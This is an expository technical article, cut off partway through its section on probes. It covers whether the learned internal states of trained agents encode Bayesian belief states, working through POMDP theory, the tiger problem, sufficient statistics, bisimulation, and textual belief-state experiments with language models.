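# Whether an agent's learned internal state tracks the belief it is meant to encode

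## What a belief state is, and what it means for a learned state to track one

In the theory of decisions under uncertainty, a belief state is a probability distribution over the possible conditions of a world that an agent cannot see in full. A robot lost in an office building might put nearly all its probability on the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and a little on the fifth. This belief changes as the robot moves and looks around. Engineers can compute it directly if they have a good map of the building and know how reliable the robot's sensors are. Most agents now trained by machine learning have no component that computes a belief this way. They carry forward a vector of numbers shaped by training, and researchers have to check for each agent whether that vector amounts to a belief about the world.

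### The exact posterior

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states s, actions a, observations o and three functions. T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent knows its own actions and receives the observations, but never sees the state. It aims to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ, less than 1, for every step of delay. Åström (1965) set out problems of this kind in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought the theory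 from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

Everything the agent has seen and done up to time t makes up its history. The exact posterior is the probability of each state given that history and the true T and O. The agent does not have to go back over the whole history to compute it. If b is the posterior before the latest step, a the action and o the new observation, Bayes' rule gives the new posterior b′:

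b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in square brackets shifts the old probabilities to the places the action is likely to have taken the agent. The factor O then weights each place by how likely the observation is there. The divisor is the same for every s′ and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the sum the prediction step and the weighting the update step.

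Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to a corridor of four squares. The third square holds a goal that the agent can recognise, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. At the start, the agent assigns probability one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step puts 0.067 on square 1, 0.3 on square 2, 0.333 on square 3 and 0.3 on square 4. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from two blank squares, because not seeing the goal is also evidence.

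Why should a distribution over present states be enough to act on, when the history contains so much more? Suppose two different histories lead to the same posterior. Then every action has the same expected immediate reward after both, namely Σₛ b(s)R(s, a). Every observation has the same probability of coming next. And since the update rule takes only b, a and o as inputs, the posteriors will still agree after that observation, and after the one that follows it. No plan can therefore earn more, on average, after one history than after the other. In symbols, the best achievable value depends on the posterior alone:

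V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the posterior that follows from b, a and o. The technical term for such a summary is a sufficient statistic, one that loses nothing needed for a stated purpose, here acting optimally (smaller summaries can suffice for narrower purposes). The agent can treat its own posterior as the fully visible state of a new decision problem and solve that problem instead.

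Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, oddly, the agent in the new problem appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the environment, so its probabilities are the real chances and the expected reward is the real expected reward. This answer is sound, but it depends entirely on the model being correct, which an agent that has had to learn its model cannot take for granted.

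### Two doors and a tiger

The best-known small example in the field also comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands before two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the rewarding door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 or from the wrong side with probability 0.15. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

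Before any growl the posterior is 0.5 for each side. One growl on the left raises the probability of "tiger on the left" to 0.85. A second growl on the left gives 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), which is 0.970. One growl on each side takes the agent back to 0.5. Each left growl multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, about 5.7, and each right growl divides them by the same number. The order of the growls therefore drops out, and so does their total. Only the difference n, left growls minus right growls, matters:

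b(left) = 0.85ⁿ ÷ (0.85ⁿ + 0.15ⁿ)

| Left growls minus right growls | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door | The same probability if growls were only 65% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 0.865 |

The example shows why the agent needs a distribution rather than a single best guess: the best action depends on how sure the agent is. The most probable state is the same after one left growl as after two. But with one decision left, opening the right-hand door after one growl loses 6.5 on average, while listening again loses only 1. After two growls, opening the door is the better choice.

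An agent's state can encode a belief without storing the probability explicitly. For an agent that starts from 0.5 and plays indefinitely, the optimal policy computed by Kaelbling and colleagues is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. A machine that follows this policy needs a counter that runs from −2 to +2. No component of the machine stores 0.85, 0.970 or any values that must sum to 1, but the counter determines the posterior exactly, because the formula converts n into b.

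But the counter does not contain the formula. A count of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.970 where growls are 85% reliable and 0.775 where they are 65% reliable. In the noisier environment, the optimal rule is to wait for a lead of five growls. So anyone who says the counter "represents" a probability of 0.970 is relying on outside knowledge of how reliable growls are. The same is true of any network whose activations a researcher translates into probabilities.

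At a minimum, tracking the exact posterior b requires that some function can turn the agent's internal state z into b after every possible history. Equivalently, two histories with different posteriors must never leave the agent in the same z. A memory that holds only the latest growl fails because it is in the same state after right–right as after left–right, where the posterior for "left" should be 0.030 and 0.5, respectively. A complete recording of every growl passes, even though the function that reads it must do all the work of computing the belief. Researchers therefore restrict the function, usually to a simple trained readout called a probe.

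### What trained agents carry instead

Almost no trained agent computes the exact posterior. The update rule requires the true T and O, which the designer of a learning system usually doesn't have. It also sums over every state, which is infeasible when the states are camera images or the contents of a computer's memory. The agent instead has a learned state, which is the internal vector it carries from its history, regardless of what that vector encodes.

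In form, a recurrent network's hidden state closely resembles a belief. The network computes its new hidden state from the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation. These are the inputs of Bayes' rule, with the old hidden state in place of the old posterior. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give this parallel as their reason for looking for beliefs inside such networks. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, instead uses attention to combine the earlier inputs at each step, so its activations need not come from a step-by-step update. A latent world model learns its own states and a transition function over them, and keeps an estimate of which state it is in. Zhu notes that nobody assumes a one-to-one match between such a latent state and the real one.

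A learned state can be called a belief without being a posterior. In *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019) call their network's vector "the belief" but acknowledge that this is a slight abuse of notation, since the vector is not a distribution over states. Other designs specify which parts of the state should encode the belief. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes an agent built on RWKV, a type of recurrent network. The part of the agent that chooses actions reads two quantities, μ for what the agent believes and Σ for how certain it is, instead of the raw hidden state. This makes the intended belief easy to find, but only training can make Σ represent uncertainty, because the same recurrence would run just as well if Σ held something else.

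Training for reward need not produce a state that encodes the full posterior. The training signal depends on the learned state only through the actions or value estimates it produces. If two internal states lead to the same outputs now and after every possible continuation, as the tiger counter and a full Bayesian calculator do, reward cannot favour one over the other. In one case from classical control theory, even optimal control requires less than the full posterior. When the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the posterior is always Gaussian, and the best controller, as Zhu recounts, multiplies the posterior mean by a fixed schedule of gains, so the action does not depend on the posterior's width.

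In practice, training also stops short of the optimum. Gangwani and colleagues judge the reward signal generally too weak to teach a network the full posterior, and they cite earlier experiments that used agents trained with privileged access to the true state as the comparison. Their own method, which trains an agent to imitate an expert, is open to a worse failure. A second network is trained to distinguish the agent's beliefs and actions from the expert's, and the agent is trained to make them indistinguishable. If the second network received only beliefs, the agent could succeed by producing the same belief vector whatever had happened. They add prediction tasks to keep the vector informative. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Wasserstein Believer* that none of the commonly added tasks guarantees that a recurrent network's summary of the history is fit for maximising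 reward.

In experiments, the learned state and the belief diverge less than the theory allows. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent agents on small mazes and simulated hikes whose true models they knew, so they could compute the posterior, or approximate it in the continuous case, and compare it with the agents' hidden states. As the agents learned, their hidden states shared more information with the posterior over variables that mattered for reward, and less with the posterior over variables that did not. This is roughly what one should expect if training for reward favors encoding only the useful part of a belief.

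*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) separates earning reward from encoding the state more sharply. The agent steers a hidden automaton, a machine with a handful of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the only reward comes at the end, if the machine stops in the right state. In one task, the automaton tracks the remainder when a binary number is divided by three. Agents trained with a weak algorithm reached 0.51 of the best achievable reward, barely above the 0.48 of random play, and a linear probe could hardly beat guessing the most common state. With a stronger algorithm, agents reached 0.96 and the probe beat that guess by 34 percentage points, close to the 36 points for agents given extra training in naming the true state. Reward and probe accuracy therefore rose together in this task. In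 a harder family of automata, where no symbol sends two different states to the same state, the probe failed for 86 of 103 machines, and in most of those cases reward was also poor. Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe failed.

Those results concern memory more than belief, as Allchin says explicitly. The agent sees every symbol, so the history determines the automaton's state and the exact posterior always puts probability 1 on a single state. An agent could pass that test and still be unable to distinguish a probability of 0.85 from one of 0.970.

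### Three meanings of "true belief"

So far the standard of comparison has been the exact posterior. People who ask what an agent "truly believes" often mean something else, and a variation on the tiger problem shows how far the answers can differ. In this version, the agent has wrongly learned that growls are 95% reliable. It hears one growl on the left, has one decision remaining, and opens the right-hand door.

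The exact posterior under the real environment is 0.85. An observer who knew exactly how the environment works and had the agent's history would assign this probability. An experimenter who built the environment can compute it, but it may not exist anywhere in the agent.

The posterior under the agent's own model is 0.95. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to a false premise. It expects to gain 4.5 by opening the door, whereas the real average is a loss of 6.5, so it can no longer count on being as well placed as it believes. The gap can be even wider when the agent has a latent world model, because the states themselves belong to the model. For this case, Avalos and colleagues give an update that has the same form as Bayes' rule above but uses the learned transition and observation functions. The result is a latent belief, which is a distribution over the states of the learned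 model. Comparing it with the exact posterior requires a map from the real states to the latent ones. Avalos and colleagues obtain this map by assuming that the learner can see the true states during training, which is more realistic in simulators and laboratories than in the open world.

The last of these is the belief that best explains the agent's actions. An observer who knows the rewards can work out that opening the right-hand door is the best last move only if the probability of "tiger on the left" exceeds 0.9. The action therefore fits 0.91, 0.95 and 0.999 equally well. If the observer is unsure how large a penalty the agent assigns to meeting the tiger, the action fits an even wider range of beliefs. An agent with the exact posterior of 0.85 that took the penalty to be 40 instead of 100 would expect to gain 2.5 by opening the door, and would open it too. A belief inferred this way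 is part of an explanation of behaviour, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the agent wants.

None of the three is the same as being right about the tiger. An exact posterior can favor the wrong side even when the reasoning is faultless. When the agent has heard two left growls and nothing else, the tiger is on the right about 3% of the time. The overconfident agent can be right despite holding the wrong probability. After a single left growl it assigns 0.95 to the left, where the tiger is only 85% of the time, but in each of those cases it opens the correct door and collects its reward. The belief that an observer infers from an agent's actions can also match the facts or miss them, whether or not it describes anything inside the agent. So a score for how often an agent is right does not show which belief it holds.

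### Four questions to put to a learned state

A claim that a learned state tracks a belief has to specify the belief, in one of these senses, and then pass four separate tests. The first is whether the belief is decodable, meaning that a separately trained readout can recover it from the state. A state can pass this test and still not change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the state is a growl counter that sticks once it reaches 2. The agent usually opens a door at that point, so the readout does well on the usual histories. But if a right growl follows two left ones, the decoded probability stays at 0.970 when it should fall back to 0.85.

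That failure belongs to the next question, whether the state is updated consistently, meaning that it changes with each observation as the belief should. A language model could pass this test, with internal odds that shift by the right factor at every growl, and still write "fifty-fifty" whenever a user asks where the tiger is.

One question is whether the agent uses the state, meaning that its actions depend causally on it. Every action the agent takes can depend on the memory that holds only the latest growl, even though nobody could decode the posterior from that memory.

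If an agent produces language, we can also ask whether its belief agrees with what it says. Even if they agree, the agent may not act accordingly. After one growl, a model might report an 85% chance that the tiger is behind one door, matching what a probe reads from its activations, and then open the other door, although a 15% chance of a tiger is too high to justify opening it.

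## What a state may leave out: sufficient statistics and bisimulation

If a probe cannot recover part of the exact posterior from an agent's state, that is a defect only if the agent needs that part. A delivery robot, for example, can do its job perfectly without recording the colour of the walls. Testing whether a learned state encodes a belief therefore requires first settling how much of the posterior the agent needs for its purpose. The theory of sufficient statistics specifies this amount exactly, and it is sometimes surprisingly small. Two agents can earn the same reward in every situation even though one agent's state lacks information that the other's contains.

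### Sufficient for what?

Let z be the summary that an agent keeps of its history h. The most demanding purpose z can serve is recovering the posterior over the hidden state. The tiger counter meets this standard.

Predicting observations can require less information. For this, z only has to determine the probability of every future sequence of observations, for every sequence of actions the agent might choose. It can therefore ignore any difference between hidden states that never affects what the agent observes.

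Earning reward can take less still. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, call z an information state if it meets two conditions:

- the expected immediate reward of each action depends on the history only through z;
- the probabilities of the next z, for each action, depend on the history only through the present z.

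They illustrate the difference between predicting rewards and predicting observations with a decision problem whose state has two parts, both visible to the agent. The reward depends on the first part, and the second part changes at random on its own. The first part alone is an information state, but it is not enough to predict the agent's next observation, because that observation includes the second part. Researchers call such cases the noisy-TV problem, because a television showing random pictures changes much of what the agent sees without affecting its reward.

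A summary from which the posterior can be recovered is enough to predict both observations and rewards, since the posterior determines both predictions. A summary that predicts observations is enough to predict rewards only if the agent observes its rewards. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that work on reinforcement learning under partial observability always assumes this, usually without mentioning it. If pressing a button reversed all later rewards but changed no observations, a summary could predict every observation without recording whether the agent had pressed the button, and so fail to predict the rewards.

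If z meets the two conditions, an agent that plans with z does as well as one that plans with its whole history. Subramanian and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, every history is worth zero. Suppose that with k steps left, the best achievable total depends on the history only through z. With k + 1 steps left, an action is worth its expected reward plus the expected value of the next z. The first condition makes the expected reward a function of z, and the second makes the probabilities of the next z a function of the current z. The value of each action is therefore a function of z, and so is the value of the best action.

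Some information states are very small. If an agent moves on a line where both the rewards and the dynamics are symmetrical about zero, it needs only its distance from zero and can forget which side it is on. Suppose instead that a machine wears out through a series of stages, and its operator can see the stage only by stopping the machine to inspect it. The operator needs just two numbers, the stage after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. The operator can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears, but, as with the growl counter, converting them into a probability for each stage requires a wear rate obtained separately.

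### States defined by the future alone

Two lines of research define a state without mentioning hidden states at all. In a predictive state representation, the state is a list of probabilities for the outcomes of possible future experiments. For the tiger problem a single entry will do: the probability p that the next growl comes from the left if the agent listens. If b is the posterior probability that the tiger is on the left, then

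p = 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b

so p is 0.745 after one left growl and 0.829 after a lead of two. Each value of p corresponds to one value of b, which means that in this problem nobody can predict growls correctly without holding the full posterior in some form. But p refers only to things that the agent can check by listening. This makes predictive states attractive for learning, because a researcher can estimate them from records of actions and observations.

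Computational mechanics, a field that studies how processes store and generate information, groups histories instead. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they have the same distribution over futures. The causal states and the transitions between them form a machine called an ε-machine, whose theory dates to work by Crutchfield and Young in 1989. For an agent that only listens to the tiger, the causal states correspond exactly to the values of the counter n, left growls minus right growls. Histories with the same n have the same distribution over futures, and histories with different n differ at least in p. Any coarser grouping would predict less well because it would combine histories with different distributions over futures.

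Causal states and predictive states both describe what the agent will observe. In the tiger problem, such a state also determines the belief about where the tiger is, but only because the growls depend on the tiger's location. When two hidden situations have the same observable consequences, a state of either kind can predict observations as well as possible and still contain no information about which situation is real.

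### When the conditions hold only roughly

Few learned states will meet the conditions exactly. For example, an agent that remembers only the last four growls it heard violates them, because earlier growls also affect the expected reward for opening a door. Many reinforcement-learning systems similarly keep only the last few video frames. Subramanian and colleagues therefore ask how much reward an agent can lose if the conditions nearly hold.

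An approximate information state consists of the summary z, a guess r̂(z, a) at the expected reward, and a guess P̂ at the probabilities of the next z. After every possible history, the guess at the reward may be wrong by at most ε. The guess at the next z may be wrong by at most δ, on some chosen measure of distance between probability distributions. The agent then plans as if r̂ and P̂ were true. In the version for discounted rewards that Sinha and Mahajan give, its expected total falls short of the best possible total by at most

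2 ÷ (1 − γ) × [ ε + γ δ ρ(V̂) ]

where V̂ is the value function that the agent computes from its guesses. The factor ρ(V̂) measures how strongly errors in the predicted next state can turn into errors in value. If the distance is total variation (here the sum of the absolute differences in probability), ρ is half the range of V̂. If it is the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving probability from where one distribution has it to where the other does, ρ is the steepest slope of V̂.

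The bound is useful for short horizons but weakens quickly as the horizon grows. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that both errors are 0.01 in total variation. With γ = 0.95, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 20, so ρ is at most 10 and the bound limits the loss to 4.2. With γ = 0.99, the total cannot exceed 100, but the formula gives a maximum loss of 101, which guarantees nothing even though the state is as accurate as before. In practice, the formula has been used more to design training objectives than to guarantee performance. Both errors can be estimated from data, so a network can be trained to reduce them. Sinha and Mahajan report that adding such an objective to a recurrent agent significantly improved its performance in the larger and more complicated environments of a grid-world benchmark.

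A small loss of reward does not mean that z is close to the posterior. The hidden state does not appear in ε, δ or V̂, so ε and δ can both be zero even when z omits most of the information in the posterior.

When the conditions fail, a state may not have a fixed meaning. Sinha and Mahajan show this for Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns the long-run value of each action. If the agent's state is not an information state, the values it settles on depend on how it behaved while learning. The tiger problem shows why. Suppose an agent remembers only the latest growl and forgets it when a door opens. If it listens once per round and then opens a door, the tiger is on the left in 85% of the cases where the agent remembers a left growl. If it instead keeps listening until it hears a growl on the left, and only then opens a door, every round contains exactly one moment with a left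 growl in memory, wherever the tiger is, so the tiger is on the left in only 50% of those cases. A probe fitted to this memory would therefore give a probability of 0.85 on data from the first behaviour and 0.5 on data from the second.

### Bisimulation: merging states with equal futures

Sufficient statistics compress histories. Bisimulation compresses the environment instead, by identifying hidden states that an agent has no need to tell apart. Divide the states into groups, and write T(C | s, a) for the total probability of moving from s into group C after action a. The division is a bisimulation if, for any two states s and t in the same group and every action a:

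- R(s, a) = R(t, a);
- T(C | s, a) = T(C | t, a) for every group C.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. They may lead to different states, as long as both are equally likely to reach each group.

This definition applies to agents that see the state. An agent that doesn't see it also learns from observations, so the second condition must require that, for every observation o and group C, the probability of moving into C and observing o is the same from s as from t. Two models are bisimilar if a single grouping of their combined states meets the conditions and both models start with the same probability on each group.

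Bisimilar models have equal optimal values, which can be proved by extending the argument about information states. Given a posterior b, form the merged belief c by adding up the probabilities within each group. States in a group have equal rewards, so c determines the expected reward of any action. They also have the same probability of producing observation o and moving to any given group, so c determines the probability of each observation. Dividing by that probability gives the next merged belief. This makes c an information state, so the optimal value depends on the posterior only through c. Bisimilar models start from the same c and have the same rewards and probabilities for each group, so their optimal values are equal, as are the expected returns of any plan that relies only on actions and observations.

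A weaker relation fixes the agent's policy π, the rule by which it chooses actions, and compares averages. States s and t are bisimilar for π if Σₐ π(a | s)R(s, a) equals Σₐ π(a | t)R(t, a), and the chances of reaching each group of bisimilar states, averaged over actions in the same way, are equal too. This guarantees only that π has the same expected return from s as from t. An agent that only listens for the tiger gets −1 at every step wherever the tiger is, so "left" and "right" are bisimilar for this policy. Merging them would discard the tiger's location, which a researcher would need to design a better policy.

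Exact bisimulation is also fragile, since the slightest difference in reward destroys it. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance d that satisfies

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a)) ]

where W is the Wasserstein distance, with d itself as the cost of moving probability from one state to another. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two visible states never differ by more than d. Suppose that one kind of tiger costs the agent 100 and another kind 99, with everything else equal. Opening the tiger's door gives a difference of 1, after which the problem restarts identically. Listening gives no immediate difference and leaves the same distance for the next step, discounted by γ. The distance is therefore 1, which is small compared with the stakes.

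### A tiger that may be asleep

Suppose the tiger problem has three hidden states: "left, awake", "left, asleep" and "right". A tiger on the left dozes off over time. It growls just as often asleep as awake, and if the agent opens its door, it wakes at once and the agent receives the usual penalty of 100. The two left-hand states are bisimilar because they have the same rewards, observations and chances of moving to either side.

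If equal numbers of growls have come from each side, the exact posterior might be (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) after a short wait and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) after a longer one. Merging the left-hand states turns both into (0.5, 0.5). In both cases, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −45 and listening has a reward of −1. One more growl on the left also brings the total for the left-hand states to 0.85 in both. The same actions are optimal after every possible continuation, so an agent that stores only the merged belief loses no expected reward.

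But if the tiger is on the left, the probability that it is awake is 60% in one situation and 20% in the other. The merged state is the same in both, so no function of it can return both probabilities. The state contains no belief about whether the tiger is asleep, not even a wrong or vague one. If a probe fails to recover this probability, that doesn't show a fault in how the agent tracks the tiger's position. Perfect reward is also not evidence that the agent tracks whether the tiger is asleep.

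The theorem shows only that an agent can drop the distinction between the two left-hand states. Experiments such as those of Lambrechts and colleagues are needed to determine whether training makes it do so.

Merging states that are bisimilar in one task can also discard information needed in another. Suppose the agent gets a new action, tiptoeing through the left-hand door, which is safe only if the tiger is asleep. The left-hand states are then no longer bisimilar, and the two posteriors call for different decisions. An agent with the full posterior could recompute its plan immediately, but one with the merged state has discarded the evidence, in this case the time that has passed, and can't recover it through further computation.

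### Two relations under one name

Researchers do not always use "bisimulation" for the same relation. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) describe a module that computes the exact posterior outside a language model and passes only that result to the model. They call states s and s′ bisimilar if, for every action, each observation is equally likely on arrival in either state, and the probability of moving into s from any given state equals the probability of moving into s′ from there. The standard definition compares transitions out of the two states, while theirs compares transitions into them and includes no condition on rewards.

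From this definition they derive that s and s′ have equal posterior probability after any history of at least one step. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the prediction step assigns both states the same probability and the update step multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Standard bisimilarity does not imply equal posteriors, as the values of 0.3 for "left, awake" and 0.2 for "left, asleep" show.

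The reverse case is just as easy to construct. A lift lets the agent out, with equal probability, into one of two rooms that look alike. On the next step, one room leads to a prize and the other to a pit. The rooms are bisimilar in the sense of Chattopadhayay and Halder, and the posterior on arrival gives each the same probability, even though they lead to very different outcomes.

| | Standard bisimulation | The relation of Chattopadhayay and Halder |
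|---|---|---|
| What must be equal | Rewards, observations and chances of moving out to each group | Observations on arrival and chances of moving in from each state |
| What follows | Equal optimal value | Equal posterior probability after the first step |
| "Left, awake" and "left, asleep" | Related | Not related |
| The prize room and the pit room | Not related | Related |

The difference determines whether an agent can recover the full posterior after merging states. If two states always have equal posterior probability, the agent can store their sum and halve it to get each one. After a standard merger, it can't recover the individual probabilities.

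Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove that the posterior is the coarsest state with which an agent can be "belief-consistent". One of their axioms requires that any two histories with the same internal state also have the same posterior over hidden states. This is sufficiency for recovering the hidden state, the most demanding of the three purposes. It rules out the merged belief by definition, so the result doesn't contradict the sleeping tiger example, where a coarser state was enough. The result is correct for an operator who wants to inspect the full posterior, but an agent that only has to earn reward can often use a coarser state.

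### An agent's model need not copy its environment

Of all the pairs of models one could compare, the most interesting is the environment and the agent's own model of it. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) studies this pair for predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Some proponents write as if this made the brain a copy of its environment. The paper describes both the environment and the brain's model as POMDPs without rewards, and treats them as coalgebras, which describe a system mathematically by what it outputs and how its state changes. Two systems with different structures can then be behaviourally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same observations over time.

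A belief over the agent's model states can be paired with a belief over the real states if, for every action, both give the same probability to every observation, and if their Bayesian updates after each observation can also be paired. This does not require matching individual states. Subramanian and colleagues describe a relation of this kind, from work by Castro and colleagues in 2009, which compares two beliefs by their entire futures and includes rewards.

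An agent with the ordinary two-state model of the tiger can stand in this relation to the environment in which the tiger may be asleep. Its belief (0.5, 0.5) pairs with both the real posterior (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). All its predictions are right, though its model has no state for a sleeping tiger. An agent's model might also distinguish striped tigers from spotted ones that growl alike, when the environment has no such difference. The agent could then assign definite probabilities to "striped" and "spotted" and never make a false prediction, even though that part of its latent belief corresponds to nothing in the environment.

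Behavioural equivalence still excludes models whose errors change their predictions. After one growl from the left, the agent that takes growls to be 95% reliable expects the next to come from the left with probability 0.905. The real probability is 0.745, so enough listening would expose the error.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider the same freedom from the perspective of someone building a simulated environment to test an AI agent. The agent can detect only what they call the interface, which is the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. However capable the agent is, it cannot distinguish between world models that generate the same interface. One model that generates the right interface simply stores the complete history.

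Rosas and colleagues find that no single model is best for every purpose, because efficiency trades off against interpretability. For example, to run the tiger game for a test agent that only listens, the tester needs to store only which side the tiger is on. To represent what the agent could have worked out from the growls, the tester needs the counter n, which has no upper limit. They also show that every model whose state an agent could calculate as it goes along can be reduced by bisimulation to one standard form, the ε-transducer, which extends causal states to systems that respond to actions. This form gives researchers a fixed target when they study what an agent has learned, and it is related to the belief geometry that they have looked for in transformers.

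A designer who cares only about memory can compress the state further by letting the internal weights be quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative. For example, if "left" has a weight of 1.1 and "right" has a weight of −0.1, the predicted probability of a left growl is 0.85 × 1.1 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.92, which is valid. A system could predict everything correctly from such a state, but the state cannot be read as a distribution over hidden states, because the probability that the tiger is on the right cannot be −0.1.

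### When the history leaks past the state

Everything so far assumes that the agent's predictions or decisions depend on its history only through z. Many systems built on language models break this assumption, because the model can reread the whole transcript at every step. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a state in such a system. Its world models read a record of actions and observations from a text game, write a summary of the situation, and predict the next observation. In the leaky design, the prediction stage sees both the summary and the record.

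Suppose a leaky model writes the word "apple" as its summary after every history and makes its predictions from the history itself. Its predictions can be perfect even though the summary contains no information. A second model with an excellent summary would have the same score, so we could not tell the two apart with any amount of prediction data. This is what Gao and colleagues mean when they call the latent state unidentifiable.

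Gao and colleagues repair this with strict mediation, in which the later stages see only the model's summary and the action. Writing "apple" now makes the model's predictions less accurate wherever the past matters. They conclude that if a strictly mediated model predicts as well as possible from the full history, its summary must be sufficient for predicting the next observation. This holds if the model always writes the same summary for the same history, but it can fail if the model picks its summary at random. For example, a model could write "left" with probability b and "right" otherwise, then predict a left growl with probability 0.85 after writing "left" and 0.15 after writing "right". After one left growl, b is 0.85, and the average prediction is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, which is exactly right, as the average is after every other history. Yet someone who sees only the word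 "left" can't tell whether the probability that the tiger is there is 0.85 or 0.970.

Another result in the same paper avoids the problem by scoring each written summary separately. Once the summary and the action are known, the history holds at most as much further information about the next observation as the model's average prediction error. This error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those the model predicts from its summary. The model in the example has a positive error on this measure, as it should. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues also had the trained models write the most likely text at each step instead of sampling, which removes the randomness.

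Training cannot pass gradients through a written summary, so Gao and colleagues use reinforcement learning to enforce strict mediation in text. For each history, the model writes several candidate summaries, several next states for each summary, and several predicted observations for each next state. Each prediction is rewarded for the facts it gets right, and each earlier text receives the average reward of the texts that follow from it. Every stage starts from a fresh prompt, which keeps the history out of the later stages.

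They tested the method with Qwen language models on TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Both simulators record the full true state, which the models never receive. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the most complex observations. "State" measures how well the summary matches the true facts needed to produce the next observation.

| Environment and model size | Next observation, leaky | Next observation, strict | State, leaky | State, strict |
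|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 4 billion parameters | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32 billion | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 4 billion | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
| ScienceWorld, 32 billion | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

The TextWorld rows are the best evidence for the argument, because the leaky and strict models predict about equally well there but the strict models write better summaries. The largest relative gain in the table, 57% for the smaller model on ScienceWorld, is harder to interpret because the strict model also predicts twice as well. Something besides the bypass may have gone wrong with the leaky model.

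The advantage grew when the models had to predict several steps ahead from their own summaries. For the smaller model on TextWorld, it rose from 5% at one step to 98% at nine steps, although the 98% is an improvement from 0.106 to only 0.210. Strict mediation did not achieve this alone. With the bypass closed, a bad summary leads to worse predictions, but the model still has to learn to write a good one. The training also rewarded summaries that were compact and that agreed with the predicted observation. When Gao and colleagues trained the smaller model on TextWorld with rewards only for correct predictions and valid format, it scored 0.345 for predicting observations nine steps ahead, below the leaky model's 0.433. With all the rewards, it scored 0.570.

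A language-model agent that keeps its whole transcript in context has no such bottleneck, so good performance does not show that the agent relies on the state a probe has found. Researchers have to intervene on that state to test whether the agent uses it, which is the purpose of causal abstraction.

Gao and colleagues note that their kind of sufficiency covers only the next observation and is weaker than what the exact posterior provides. Longer predictions are sound only if the model's transitions between summaries are also accurate. The summaries are also less like beliefs than the paper's title suggests. In the experiments they are lists of facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge, with no place for a probability. A model would write the same line whether it gave that fact a probability of 1 or slightly above one half, so the scores measure whether a model has kept the right facts.

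## Reading beliefs out of network activations

Researchers usually test whether a network's activations encode a belief by training a probe, a separate and much simpler model that predicts the belief from the activations. In small networks trained on artificial data, probes have recovered exact posteriors in fine detail. Results from real language models have been far less conclusive, and even a perfect probe does not show how confident the agent is.

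### How researchers train and score a probe

A researcher runs the network on many histories and records its activations a at each step. For each history, the researcher also computes the exact posterior b from the true model of the environment. The simplest probe is then an affine map, fitted by ordinary linear regression:

b ≈ Wa + c

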